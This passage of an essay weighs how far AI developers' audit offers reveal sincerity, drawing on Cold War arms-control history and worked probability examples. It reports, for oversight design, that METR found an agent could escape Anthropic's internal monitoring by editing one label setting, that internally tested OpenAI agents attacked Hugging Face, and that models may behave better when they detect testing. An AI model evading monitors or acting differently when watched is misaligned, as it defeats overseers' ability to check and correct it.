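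But sometimes the side making an offer doesn't intend it to be refused. In the political scientist Charles Cameron's account of vetoes, Congress doesn't know exactly what the president will accept and sometimes asks for too much. An outsider who sees only a bill and a veto can't easily tell whether Congress misjudged the president or wanted the veto. Similarly, an outsider who sees only an audit offer and a refusal can't easily tell whether the developer wanted the refusal.

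The terms of an offer can help show whether the developer is sincere, because the developer chooses them and they affect the chance of acceptance. A sincere developer wants the offer to be accepted, while an insincere one would prefer a refusal. Suppose an extra clause would cut the chance of acceptance from 0.6 to 0.1. If the insincere developer can't back out, the clause raises its expected gain from 0.6 to 2.6, but it lowers the sincere developer's from 6.6 to 3.6. A clause that the offer doesn't need and the other side can't accept is therefore evidence against the developer's sincerity. If the public withheld credit whenever it noticed such a clause, the insincere developer would do better to leave it out.

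### The "joker" clause

Joseph Nogee, a political scientist at the University of Houston, examined the Cold War arms talks of 1945 to 1959 and concluded that each side tried to reject the other's proposals without seeming to sabotage the discussions. In *The diplomacy of disarmament* (1960), he argued that every plan combined popular proposals with at least one feature, the "joker", that the other side could not accept. The joker forced a refusal, and the proposer could then claim that the other side opposed disarmament altogether. Nogee and John Spanier made the case at book length in *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962).

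The theory explains why the two sides kept appearing to narrow their differences but never agreed. According to Nogee, a government could concede a point once its joker was no longer useful, as long as it introduced another. His example is the talks on troop numbers. In 1952 the Western powers proposed a ceiling of 1 to 1.5 million men each for the American, Soviet and Chinese forces. The Soviet Union held out for equal one-third cuts, which would have preserved its numerical lead. In May 1955 it accepted the Western figures, but only if states gave up their bases in other countries, which Nogee read as a demand to dissolve the Western alliances. A year later the United States rejected the figures it had proposed and asked for 2.5 million. Its negotiator, Harold Stassen, said the West had suggested the lower numbers under conditions that the Soviet Union didn't accept.

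Both explanations are reasonable, which is a weakness in the theory. After any failed negotiation, a critic can pick the clause the other side disliked most and call it a joker. Nogee conceded that some of these clauses may have been bargaining points and others may have reflected unresolved disputes inside a government. He also thought the pattern was clearer in Soviet proposals than in Western ones, but he was judging Soviet intentions from the outside.

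A better test is whether the proposer drops the clause once it becomes the main obstacle. In June 1957 the Soviet Union reversed its policy and agreed to international control posts on its territory to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. The United States accepted the idea "in principle" but added a demand that Moscow was unlikely to meet, to stop producing nuclear material for weapons. Nogee called this demand the American joker. Washington dropped it early in 1959, while talks on a ban were under way, so it looks more like a bargaining point, or a joker that had become too embarrassing to keep.

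### The Baruch Plan

The most famous suspected joker appeared in the first American plan for controlling nuclear weapons, when only the United States had them. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage dangerous atomic activities everywhere and would inspect or license the rest. The United States would give up its bombs in stages. Violators would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

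Baruch had added the part about punishment. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, an earlier draft, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, had left enforcement out to avoid terms that suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union. It was well known how strongly Moscow felt about its veto. Nogee argued that the plan didn't need the clause, because other countries could have acted against a violator in self-defence. He accepted that it might have been a bargaining point, but noted that the United States never offered to drop it.

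Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period's lessons for AI governance, suggest a less calculating reason for Baruch's stubbornness. He had told the American public that the veto clause was vital, which left him little room to retreat. They are more troubled by the order of the stages. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States had to reveal anything comparable. The Americans could have learned what they wanted and then abandoned the process with little loss, an option that Zaidi and Dafoe call a "hidden U.S. veto". This is the low-loss exit from the worked example, except that here the sender would also have left with some valuable information.

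Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, made the same objection at the time. He said the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium reserves. Under the plan, he said, it would have to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

Historians still disagree about whether the Americans were sincere. The preface to *The Baruch Plan*, a study printed by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the plan "an early, serious attempt" at international control. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Shane Maddock considers the plan a deliberate propaganda ploy, and that most historians now think Baruch was at best weakly committed to international control. Baruch and his advisers thought the plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and they preferred no agreement to a weaker one because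 they expected the country to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades.

The disagreement comes partly from treating the United States as a single actor. The scientists and officials behind the Acheson–Lilienthal Report seem to have believed that it could work. President Truman was interested early in 1946 but had lost interest by the middle of the year, and he picked Baruch because, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he trusted him to defend American interests. Nogee doubted that Congress would have agreed even if Moscow had accepted. If sincerity means that the sender would carry out the offer, the honesty of the people who drafted it isn't enough. Similarly, a company's safety staff may be sincere about an audit offer that its board would cancel if somebody accepted it.

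Moscow answered five days later with a plan that looks even more likely to be rejected. Andrei Gromyko proposed that all states destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty, that each state punish violations under its own laws, and that the veto remain. Since only the United States had such weapons, it would have had to disarm first and trust the Soviet Union not to build any. Historians believe that Soviet leaders expected a refusal and proposed the plan as propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

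Soviet documents add to the doubt about whether better American terms would have succeeded. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's collection of them, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, presents Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, as attentive to the negotiations but not necessarily convinced that an agreement was possible or even desirable. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it. Both superpowers had kept working on their weapons during the negotiations, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

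### Open Skies

At the Geneva summit on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory without limit. He explained the idea to the Soviet leaders at a buffet that evening. Bohlen (1955), the American diplomat who wrote the *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, described Nikita Khrushchev's reaction as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev objected that the flights would merely confirm the fragmentary information both intelligence services already had, and would leave both sides' armaments as they were. He added that he was convinced of Eisenhower's sincerity.

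Khrushchev may only have been polite, but his position was consistent, because a receiver can be quite sure that the sender would carry out an offer and still not want to accept it.

Later accounts quote Eisenhower as saying that he had known the Soviets would never accept, and that their refusal would make them look like the main obstacle to arms control. This doesn't prove the offer was insincere, because he could expect a refusal and still be ready to go through with the flights. He also had good reason to want them. The Soviet Union was a closed society, so the United States stood to learn far more from mutual transparency than it gave away, as the Stimson Center explains in its account of his reasoning. He would have gained from acceptance, like the +6 in the example, and refusal still earned him credit. *Open Skies*, a history of the proposal and its later revival, likewise describes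 it as a way both to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament and, if Moscow accepted, to lift the secrecy around its armed forces. It is less clear whether Congress and the Pentagon would have let Soviet planes photograph whatever they liked, since the refusal meant they never had to decide.

Eisenhower got credit for the offer in December 1955, when the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7, over Soviet opposition, to give priority to his plan alongside a Soviet one for inspection on the ground. But the offer soon became a burden. *Open Skies vs. Closed Doors*, an article from the period in Air & Space Forces Magazine, complained that the Russians showed no sign of feeling pressure and that the American commitment to the idea had "boomeranged". Because Washington so obviously wanted aerial inspection, Moscow could hold out for something in return. In July 1956 the United States began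 photographing Soviet territory from U-2 spy planes without permission.

In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, Russia and more than twenty other countries signed a treaty that allowed observation flights over one another's territory. A country's refusal in one decade is weak evidence of what it will accept later, under other leaders.

### When the other side says yes

Ronald Reagan's zero option looked even less acceptable than Open Skies. On 18 November 1981 he offered to cancel the planned deployment of new American medium-range missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its existing missiles of that kind. Alexander Haig, Reagan's first secretary of state, opposed the idea inside the administration and wrote in his memoir, *Caveat* (1984), that it was absurd to expect the Soviets to agree. *Deadly Gambits* (1984), by the journalist Strobe Talbott,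 describes Pentagon officials, above all Richard Perle, who were content with a deadlock that allowed the deployment to go ahead. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks in November 1983, as the first missiles arrived.

Yet Moscow eventually accepted a broader ban. The treaty that Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987 barred both countries from having any ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The United States kept to an offer that many of its own officials had expected to fail.

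Historians disagree about what this shows about 1981. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), argues that Reagan truly wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. If so, the president and some of his advisers supported the same proposal for opposite reasons. The treaty doesn't show what the administration would have done if Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet leader, had accepted at once. By 1987 the American missiles were already in Europe, so the trade was more equal, and Gorbachev badly wanted to reduce the burden of military spending. Even then, Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger publicly warned against the deal. But Reagan had made the offer so simple and public that he would have struggled to explain a refusal.

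Soviet acceptance also showed that the United States was less open to inspection than its offer implied. The United States had proposed inspections of almost any suspicious site at short notice, and the Soviet Union had long resisted anything so intrusive. When Gorbachev's negotiators accepted the principle in 1987, the United States scaled back its own demand, partly because its intelligence agencies and defence contractors didn't want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. The final treaty allowed inspections only at specified places. While American officials could rely on the Soviet Union to refuse, they hadn't needed to work out how much inspection their own country could accept.

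A developer that offers auditors access to "everything" may be in the same position. Its lawyers and security staff may not look closely at what "everything" includes until an auditor asks for the training data.

### Acting before the other side agrees

Gorbachev began his own campaign for a test ban by halting Soviet tests. In July 1985 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined in. Reagan declined, arguing that the United States needed to keep testing and that nobody could adequately verify a ban. On the day of Gorbachev's announcement, the White House invited Soviet experts to Nevada to measure an American explosion with their own instruments. The Soviet government declined. Each government had made an offer that suited its own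 position, and dismissed the other's as propaganda.

American officials had some reason to be suspicious, since the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. Nogee observed that an earlier Soviet test halt, in March 1958, also came right after a Soviet series and right before an American one. A state gives up very little by pausing when it has nothing ready to test, so the timing of a pause matters as much as its length.

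But this time Gorbachev extended the pause several times, and it lasted until February 1987, while the United States carried out more than twenty tests. Each extension gave up something the original announcement hadn't. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits scientists on both sides with persuading Gorbachev to start and prolong the halt, despite resistance from the Soviet military. That account fits poorly with the idea that the halt was purely for publicity, although Gorbachev certainly wanted the publicity too.

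The scientists also found a way around the American refusal. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near each country's main test site. That July American seismologists were recording ground movements in Kazakhstan, within a few hundred kilometres of the Soviet site. Washington had not accepted anything, but outsiders could now check part of what Moscow claimed. When the Soviet Union resumed testing, it required the Americans to switch off their instruments during its explosions. Even so, it had admitted foreigners with scientific equipment to a region it had kept closed for decades.

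The two governments followed in 1988 with the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and Americans measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. Brundage names the experiment as an inspiration for pilot projects in AI verification and describes it as a test of whether anyone could detect underground explosions, but the dispute was about how to measure their size. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the United States had accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. After the experiment the two sides agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

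By then, Moscow had gone from dismissing the offer to let foreign experts measure a nuclear test, as it did in 1985, to treating such measurements as routine enough to write into a treaty. Much of this change came from the better political climate. But the experiment also required far less than a test ban did, since each side only had to let the other measure one explosion at a known place and time.

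### What a refusal reveals about the receiver

A receiver that refuses inspection often has something to hide, but it may be hiding weakness. In 1955 the Soviet Union was well behind the United States in military strength and didn't want American cameras to reveal how far. A developer that has fallen behind its competitors might turn down joint testing for the same reason, even if its safety work is excellent.

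A receiver may also refuse because it would lose more than the sender. Nogee thought the Soviet fear of inspection was justified, because the West would learn much more about the secretive Soviet Union than the Soviets would learn about the open West. He also cited the Nobel Peace Prize winner Philip Noel-Baker, who argued that the agreements on offer had never benefited Moscow enough to outweigh the disadvantages of the controls. Soviet officials also doubted that impartial inspectors existed. A small AI company might reasonably have the same doubt about an audit body funded by its largest competitor.

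Sometimes no offer can work. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a trade-off in which any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would expose the other to serious risk. They find it hard to imagine a scheme in 1946 that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to the Soviet government to threaten its existence. Two honest governments could have failed to agree under those conditions. In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes*, the blogger Signore Galilei (2026) draws the same lesson for superintelligent AI, arguing that the best people can negotiate in the best faith and still fail to reach an agreement.

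A refusal is usually weak evidence of bad intentions. Suppose a receiver with bad intentions would refuse a particular offer 90% of the time, and one with good intentions would refuse it 60% of the time because of secrecy or unequal terms. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should be only 60% confident of bad intentions after a refusal. If the terms were so fair that a well-meaning receiver would refuse only 10% of the time, that confidence should be 90%. A sender who wants to learn about the other side's intentions therefore has to make an offer that a reasonable party could accept. An unreasonable offer can still embarrass the other side, as long as the public doesn't read the terms.

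Negotiating isn't good evidence of peaceful intentions either. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that states frequently use arms talks to gain a competitive advantage, though scholars often treat the talks as a sign of growing cooperation. A developer could similarly accept a rival's offer of joint testing mainly to learn how the rival's models work.

### Making an offer harder to dismiss

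The American psychologist Charles Osgood thought that one side could break a deadlock like this by moving first. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) he proposed Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step and its date, and invites the other to reciprocate. It takes the step on time, in a way the other side can check, even if the other side has promised nothing. It always keeps enough strength to defend itself, and takes bigger risks only as the other side reciprocates.

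A first step can separate sincere from insincere developers in the worked example, because the sender bears the loss whatever the receiver decides. Suppose a developer must do something that leaves it 3.5 worse off before anyone will credit its offer, such as giving an outside evaluator its full record of safety incidents. An insincere developer would then lose by making the offer, however likely acceptance was, because the credit is worth only 3. A sincere developer wants the audit, so it would still gain if the chance of acceptance were above about 8%. But the loss from the step has to exceed the credit. If the step impressed the public enough to raise the credit to 5, an insincere developer that could back out with little loss would once more gain by making the offer. Anthropic's training delay had the right form because it didn't depend on what any rival did, but judging it as a first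 step would require knowing how much the company lost by it and how much goodwill it gained.

The standard example of GRIT is President Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963, in which he said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni traced the matching gestures that followed over the next few months. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning atmospheric tests that August. It's difficult to credit GRIT alone, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both the American and Soviet governments only eight months before the speech. Kennedy's promise was also partly conditional, and the United States had completed a large series of atmospheric tests the previous year. Still, unlike a proposal for talks, the speech meant that a new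 American test would break a public promise.

Precise terms make it harder for a developer to back out. If the developer names the auditors, the starting date, the records they may see and their right to publish, everyone can see who is responsible when the audit doesn't happen. If it offers only "appropriate access", it can blame the failure on a misunderstanding. Precise terms can also expose a joker, a condition the other side can't accept, before that side has to refuse the offer. Wallace found the imbalance in the Baruch Plan because the plan specified which steps came first.

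A standing invitation is riskier for an insincere sender because it gives the receiver time to change its mind. If the chance of acceptance is 20% a year, the chance that somebody accepts within seven years is about 79%, above the 75% at which an insincere developer in the example would regret the offer. The zero option took six years to be accepted. A standing invitation adds this risk only if the developer can't quietly withdraw it, so the offer needs a fixed term or some public notice of cancellation.

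Finally, the sender can make its offer easy to accept. It can open its own records before it asks for the receiver's, let the receiver start with a single test, or let a neutral party hold whatever the inspectors learn. Even then, a government institute with five technical staff may turn down complete access because it can't spare anyone to use it. A developer that wanted its offer accepted could help pay for independent experts whom the institute chose, or extend the invitation to universities and nonprofits, as the Soviet Academy did when the White House declined its invitation.

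## How much can an audit prove about the developer that invited it?

An audit offer is less informative when the auditors are less likely to find what an insincere developer would hide. Suppose an official thinks a developer is equally likely to be sound, meaning that it does what it claims to do about safety, or unsound. If auditors give clean reports to 95% of sound developers and 70% of unsound ones, a clean report raises the official's confidence that the developer is sound from 50% to 95/(95 + 70), or about 58%. If they pass only 20% of unsound developers, it raises that confidence to 95/(95 + 20), or about 83%.

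The weaker audit is more useful when it finds a problem. Its adverse reports go to 5 sound developers and 30 unsound ones, so an adverse report should cut the official's confidence to about 14%. Five clean reports in a row would raise confidence to about 82%, if each team had an independent chance of finding a problem. If all five teams tested the same public model and the problem was in an internal one, the last four reports would add nothing.

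Auditors who pass 70% of unsound developers have a detection rate of 30%, the break-even point in the earlier worked example. At 80% detection, no insincere developer in that example would offer an audit, so offering a strong audit is evidence of sincerity even before the audit starts. Nobody has measured detection rates for AI audits, so an official has to estimate them from the terms of the audit.

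### What the auditors can see

A developer can get an accurate and favourable report by inviting auditors to look at the right thing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging a whole company by one part of it. They describe four ways this can happen:

- Auditors examine the flagship product while a riskier internal model goes unexamined.
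- The company loosens a filter or adds a tool after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the system in use.
- Components that are safe separately become unsafe in combination.
- The public product is secure, but the company guards its model weights badly.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the evaluators examined, and not to a brand or a family of models. Companies have a commercial interest in extending it further, since "independently audited" is more persuasive in an advertisement without the list of exclusions.

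The most serious omission from outside audits is the developer's internal models. Outside evaluators have mostly done pre-release tests through an API, an interface for sending queries and reading the answers. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue that this gives evaluators little insight into how developers use and control AI inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI's internal testing, so even a flawless report on its public products wouldn't have covered them.

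Auditors can also get different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they see only the model's answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model reached them, such as its written reasoning, and white-box access includes the weights and internal activity. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research that found black-box access insufficient for many rigorous audits, and notes that developers decide who gets which kind.

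But even complete access to a model won't show whether managers ignored a warning about it. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to test systems directly, question staff and read internal records, so they can check each source against the others. They also suggest testing copies of a model saved during training. If a worrying tendency grew and then dropped sharply, the model might have improved, or it might have learned to hide the tendency. Evaluators who saw only the finished version wouldn't know to investigate.

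METR's first pilot at Anthropic, in March 2026, shows what deeper access can add. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. The monitor covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. An agent could change the label, and so escape monitoring altogether, by editing a single setting. METR thought that some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" without specific technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. When METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI that summer, they had six days on site and could neither query the model involved nor directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues add that the evaluators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to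 AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Auditors who visit briefly also don't see what the developer does after they leave. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because companies often change their internal models, tools and monitoring. An insincere developer could behave well for three weeks much more easily than for three years.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At each higher level, auditors see more and take less on trust.

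| Level | What auditors examine | What a favourable result supports | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One system for a few weeks or months, mainly through an API, plus some internal documents and interviews with key staff | The system shows no glaring problems under standard tests | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
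| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice for months, with grey-box access, decision records and interviews across departments | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Any system or decision, over several years, with white-box access and continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampered monitoring, collusion, compromised hardware |
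| AAL-4, very high | Everything, continuously, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | The company is complying, even if it has the means and motive to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately, and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, and that with heavy investment AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They intend AAL-4 for uses such as checking agreements between states.

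By very rough estimates, an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the two highest levels cost several million dollars a year. A frontier developer can afford any of these, so one that refuses an audit is probably more concerned about secrecy, delay or what the auditors might find than about the fee.

AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits are much better at finding mistakes than lies, which is a problem for a suspicious receiver. Auditors at AAL-1 take the company's statements largely at face value, and even at AAL-2 they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. But whether it would deceive them is a large part of what a rival wants to know.

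The lower levels are still useful despite this limit. Many insincere developers probably don't forge records, but skip a test when a deadline approaches or publish only the three good results out of ten. AAL-2 auditors have a decent chance of noticing either. An AAL-2 audit might pass close to 20% of such developers, as in the example, but 70% seems more realistic for developers that falsify their logs. A receiver should therefore decide what sort of dishonesty it is worried about before deciding how much weight to give a clean report.

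### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). About half the plants continued to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had outside experts recheck 20% of their visits. In the second year, the researchers also paid accurate auditors more.

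Auditors hired by the plants reported 73% of airborne particle readings as just below the legal limit (between 75% and 100% of it), but independent rechecks found only 19% in that range. Under the new arrangement, auditors reported 39% in that range and rechecks found 14%, so the bias shrank considerably but didn't disappear. Plants under the new arrangement also became cleaner. For example, the average level of organic pollution in their wastewater was about half that of the other plants.

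Duflo and colleagues also tried doubling government inspections at randomly chosen plants. Preliminary results showed more citations and more threats of closure, but no significant increase in costly penalties and no significant fall in pollution. More inspections may therefore achieve little if the plants that fail face no serious consequences.

The experiment simultaneously changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work, so it can't show which change mattered most. A second team could also measure the same chimney a few days later to find out whether the first team's reading was right. Nobody has a comparable instrument for a model's alignment, so a recheck is less likely to expose an AI auditor who slants a conclusion.

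AI companies have about as much influence over their audits as the Gujarat plants had before the reform. According to Kalkar and colleagues, they largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what the public sees and how others interpret the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate", and in practice the developer usually decides when an assessment is appropriate.

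An evaluator can depend on a developer without taking a fee. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If an evaluator could lose access to the next model because of harsh findings, that access has much the same effect as a fee.

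Brundage and colleagues recommend several protections that are common in other industries. An auditor's pay shouldn't depend on the result, no client should provide too much of an auditor's income, and people who move between a developer and an auditor should wait before working on that developer's audits. Auditors should also keep consulting separate from auditing. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a harsh audit would have put both fees at risk. Insurers, regulators or an industry levy could fund audits instead. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these alternatives because there is little evidence on them.

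Governments have started to set some of the missing rules. A California law of September 2026 lets the state certify evaluators that demonstrate expertise and independence, though it doesn't require any developer to hire one. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. Until such requirements take effect, a developer could make its offer more convincing by letting a regulator, or even a critic, choose the auditor, because an insincere developer would have good reason to keep that choice for itself.

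Receivers could also rely on researchers the developer did not invite. These researchers don't need to please the company, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* notes that they risk losing access or facing legal threats when they probe its models. Some have called for a legal safe harbour to protect them.

### What silence means when the developer can block a report

Suppose a developer hires the stronger auditors, who pass only 20% of unsound developers, but can stop them from publishing an adverse report. If everybody knows that the audit took place and when the report was due, blocking the report doesn't help the developer. Developers would block only adverse reports, so a missing report should lower a receiver's confidence that the developer is sound to about 6%, just as an adverse report would.

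Blocking a bad report works better when the audit is secret. Suppose half of sound developers and half of unsound ones commission an audit, and nobody outside knows which ones. Out of 100 sound developers, about 52 then publish nothing, nearly all because they had no audit. Out of 100 unsound ones, 90 publish nothing, 50 because they had no audit and 40 because they blocked the report. Silence should now lower confidence that a developer is sound only from 50% to about 37%, because outsiders can't tell a blocked report from an audit that never happened.

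Secrecy also weakens clean reports as evidence. If a developer can secretly hire three independent teams and publish any clean report, an unsound developer's chance of having one to publish rises from 20% to about 49%. A published clean report then supports about 67% confidence that the developer is sound, down from 83%. If developers can instead turn half of all adverse reports into clean ones by editing out the awkward parts, a clean report supports only about 62% confidence.

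These effects give a developer another reason to name the auditor and the publication date in advance. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving developers a narrow right to remove sensitive information, with evaluators keeping editorial control and telling readers whether any removal affects the conclusions. As a partial precedent, METR has read the unredacted version of a company's safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. The terms that evaluators negotiated with Anthropic and OpenAI later in 2026 are a separate matter, but these calculations show why developers and evaluators would argue over publication.

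### When refusing a check looks like guilt

Some developers refuse any audit, and economists have an argument for treating this as an admission of guilt. Milgrom (1981) showed in *Good News and Bad News* that buyers should expect any product information a seller withholds to be unfavourable. Sanford Grossman reached the same result independently that year.

In a simple example, five developers have safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each knows its own score and can prove it for free. Receivers can't see the scores, so they assume every silent developer has the average score of the silent group. If all five stay silent, each is treated as a 3, so the developers with scores of 4 and 5 gain by proving theirs. The average of the remaining three is 2, so the developer with a 3 proves its score too. That leaves an average of 1.5, so the developer with a 2 does the same. Only the developer with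 a 1 stays silent, and receivers can infer its score from its silence.

The argument fails if an audit harms the developer enough. Suppose an audit takes 1.2 points from each developer because it may leak trade secrets or expose a security weakness. The developers with scores of 4 and 5 still agree to one. The developer with a 3 would end up with 1.8, and it can get 2 by staying silent alongside the two worst. A receiver who assumes the worst about every silent developer will then misjudge the one with a 3. If an audit takes 3 points, even the best developer stays silent, and receivers learn nothing from its silence. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2021), in *Disclosing to informed traders*, reach a similar result for company managers and investors. When disclosure is costly and investors know that the manager has the information, the manager discloses only sufficiently good news.

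Receivers' knowledge matters here, as investors' knowledge does in that model. A developer that has never tested for a danger can truthfully say it has no results to show. If receivers accept this excuse, a developer that fears bad news has a reason not to run the test. Outside auditors can address this problem only if they can choose their own tests.

In some markets, the best performers stay silent about their ratings. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites studies in which top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and the highest-rated restaurants didn't disclose their hygiene ratings. This looks like the countersignalling described earlier, but it's a weak excuse for an AI company's silence, because customers can't inspect a training run the way diners can taste food.

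Developers have a better excuse for keeping dangerous details secret. Canada's AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency but would still withhold test materials about weapons, hacking and ways around a model's safeguards, according to a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Publishing them would help attackers and could spoil later tests if developers trained new models on the questions.

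A receiver can test these excuses by asking for a less costly version of the check. Evaluators might work in the developer's offices on its own computers, or look at a random sample of training material instead of all of it. If such precautions cut the cost in the example from 1.2 to 0.4, every developer except the worst would come forward. Receivers learn little about a company when it refuses to send its training data to an outside laboratory, but they learn more if it also refuses to let a vetted evaluator read a sample in a locked room.

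Brundage and colleagues want auditors to reason similarly during an audit, drawing adverse conclusions when a company denies access without adequate justification, as standards for financial auditors already allow. The company would need a fair way to dispute those conclusions, since otherwise an auditor could demand anything and treat each refusal as evidence against the company.

### What evaluators say they can't yet measure

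Even an independent auditor with excellent access has to rely on the available tests, and the people who design those tests acknowledge their weaknesses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. She thinks evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex, because groups of agents working together add many more sources of variation.

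Models may also notice that they are being tested and behave better. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that evaluators are losing the ability to test models that don't believe anyone is watching. This is a serious problem for the Bayesian example, because an unsound developer whose model behaves well only during tests gets a clean report even if the developer and the auditor are both honest. Hiring a more independent auditor won't fix this.

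Lack of time also limits what an audit can prove. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to evaluate the Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. The voluntary standard under which SecureBio disclosed this says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, said that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. A finding of "no evidence" after four days could mean that there is no danger or that the evaluators didn't have time to find it.

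Failing to find a problem is also weaker evidence than finding one. If testers get a model to help design a weapon, they know that it can, but if they fail, a more skilled team might still succeed. The worst behaviour testers observe is therefore only a lower limit on the worst the model could do.

The evaluators who list these problems still think their work is worth doing. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, called evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current AIs don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals beyond the task. That conclusion would need fresh evidence for the next generation of models.

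### Honest about a practice that isn't safe

Auditors can often confirm that a company does what it claims more easily than they can confirm that this is enough to make its models safe. At AAL-2, for example, they might reproduce a company's tests and check that it followed its own rules before releasing a model. If it did, this is good evidence that the company was honest about its release process. But if the company tests for the wrong dangers, or its rules allow too much risk, it can follow those rules and still release a dangerous model.

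Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that a company's tests catch half of the dangerous ones without ever flagging a safe one. Suppose also that auditors prove beyond doubt that the company runs every test and never releases a model that fails. A model that passes still has about a 5% chance of being dangerous. Better auditing of the company's honesty can't reduce that risk, because it comes from dangerous models that the tests miss.

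METR's work on Anthropic's monitoring system shows how a developer can be honest and still have flawed safeguards. Nobody had known about the weaknesses METR found, so they are evidence that the safeguard was flawed, not that the company was hiding its flaws. Anthropic took a real risk of embarrassment by inviting METR to attack the system, which counts somewhat in favour of its sincerity. A rival or state could reasonably become more confident in the company's candour and less confident in its monitoring.

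Vague safety policies, like vague offers, are easy to honour. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers' policies often set a very high bar for what counts as unacceptable risk, and that their claims about safeguards are often imprecise.

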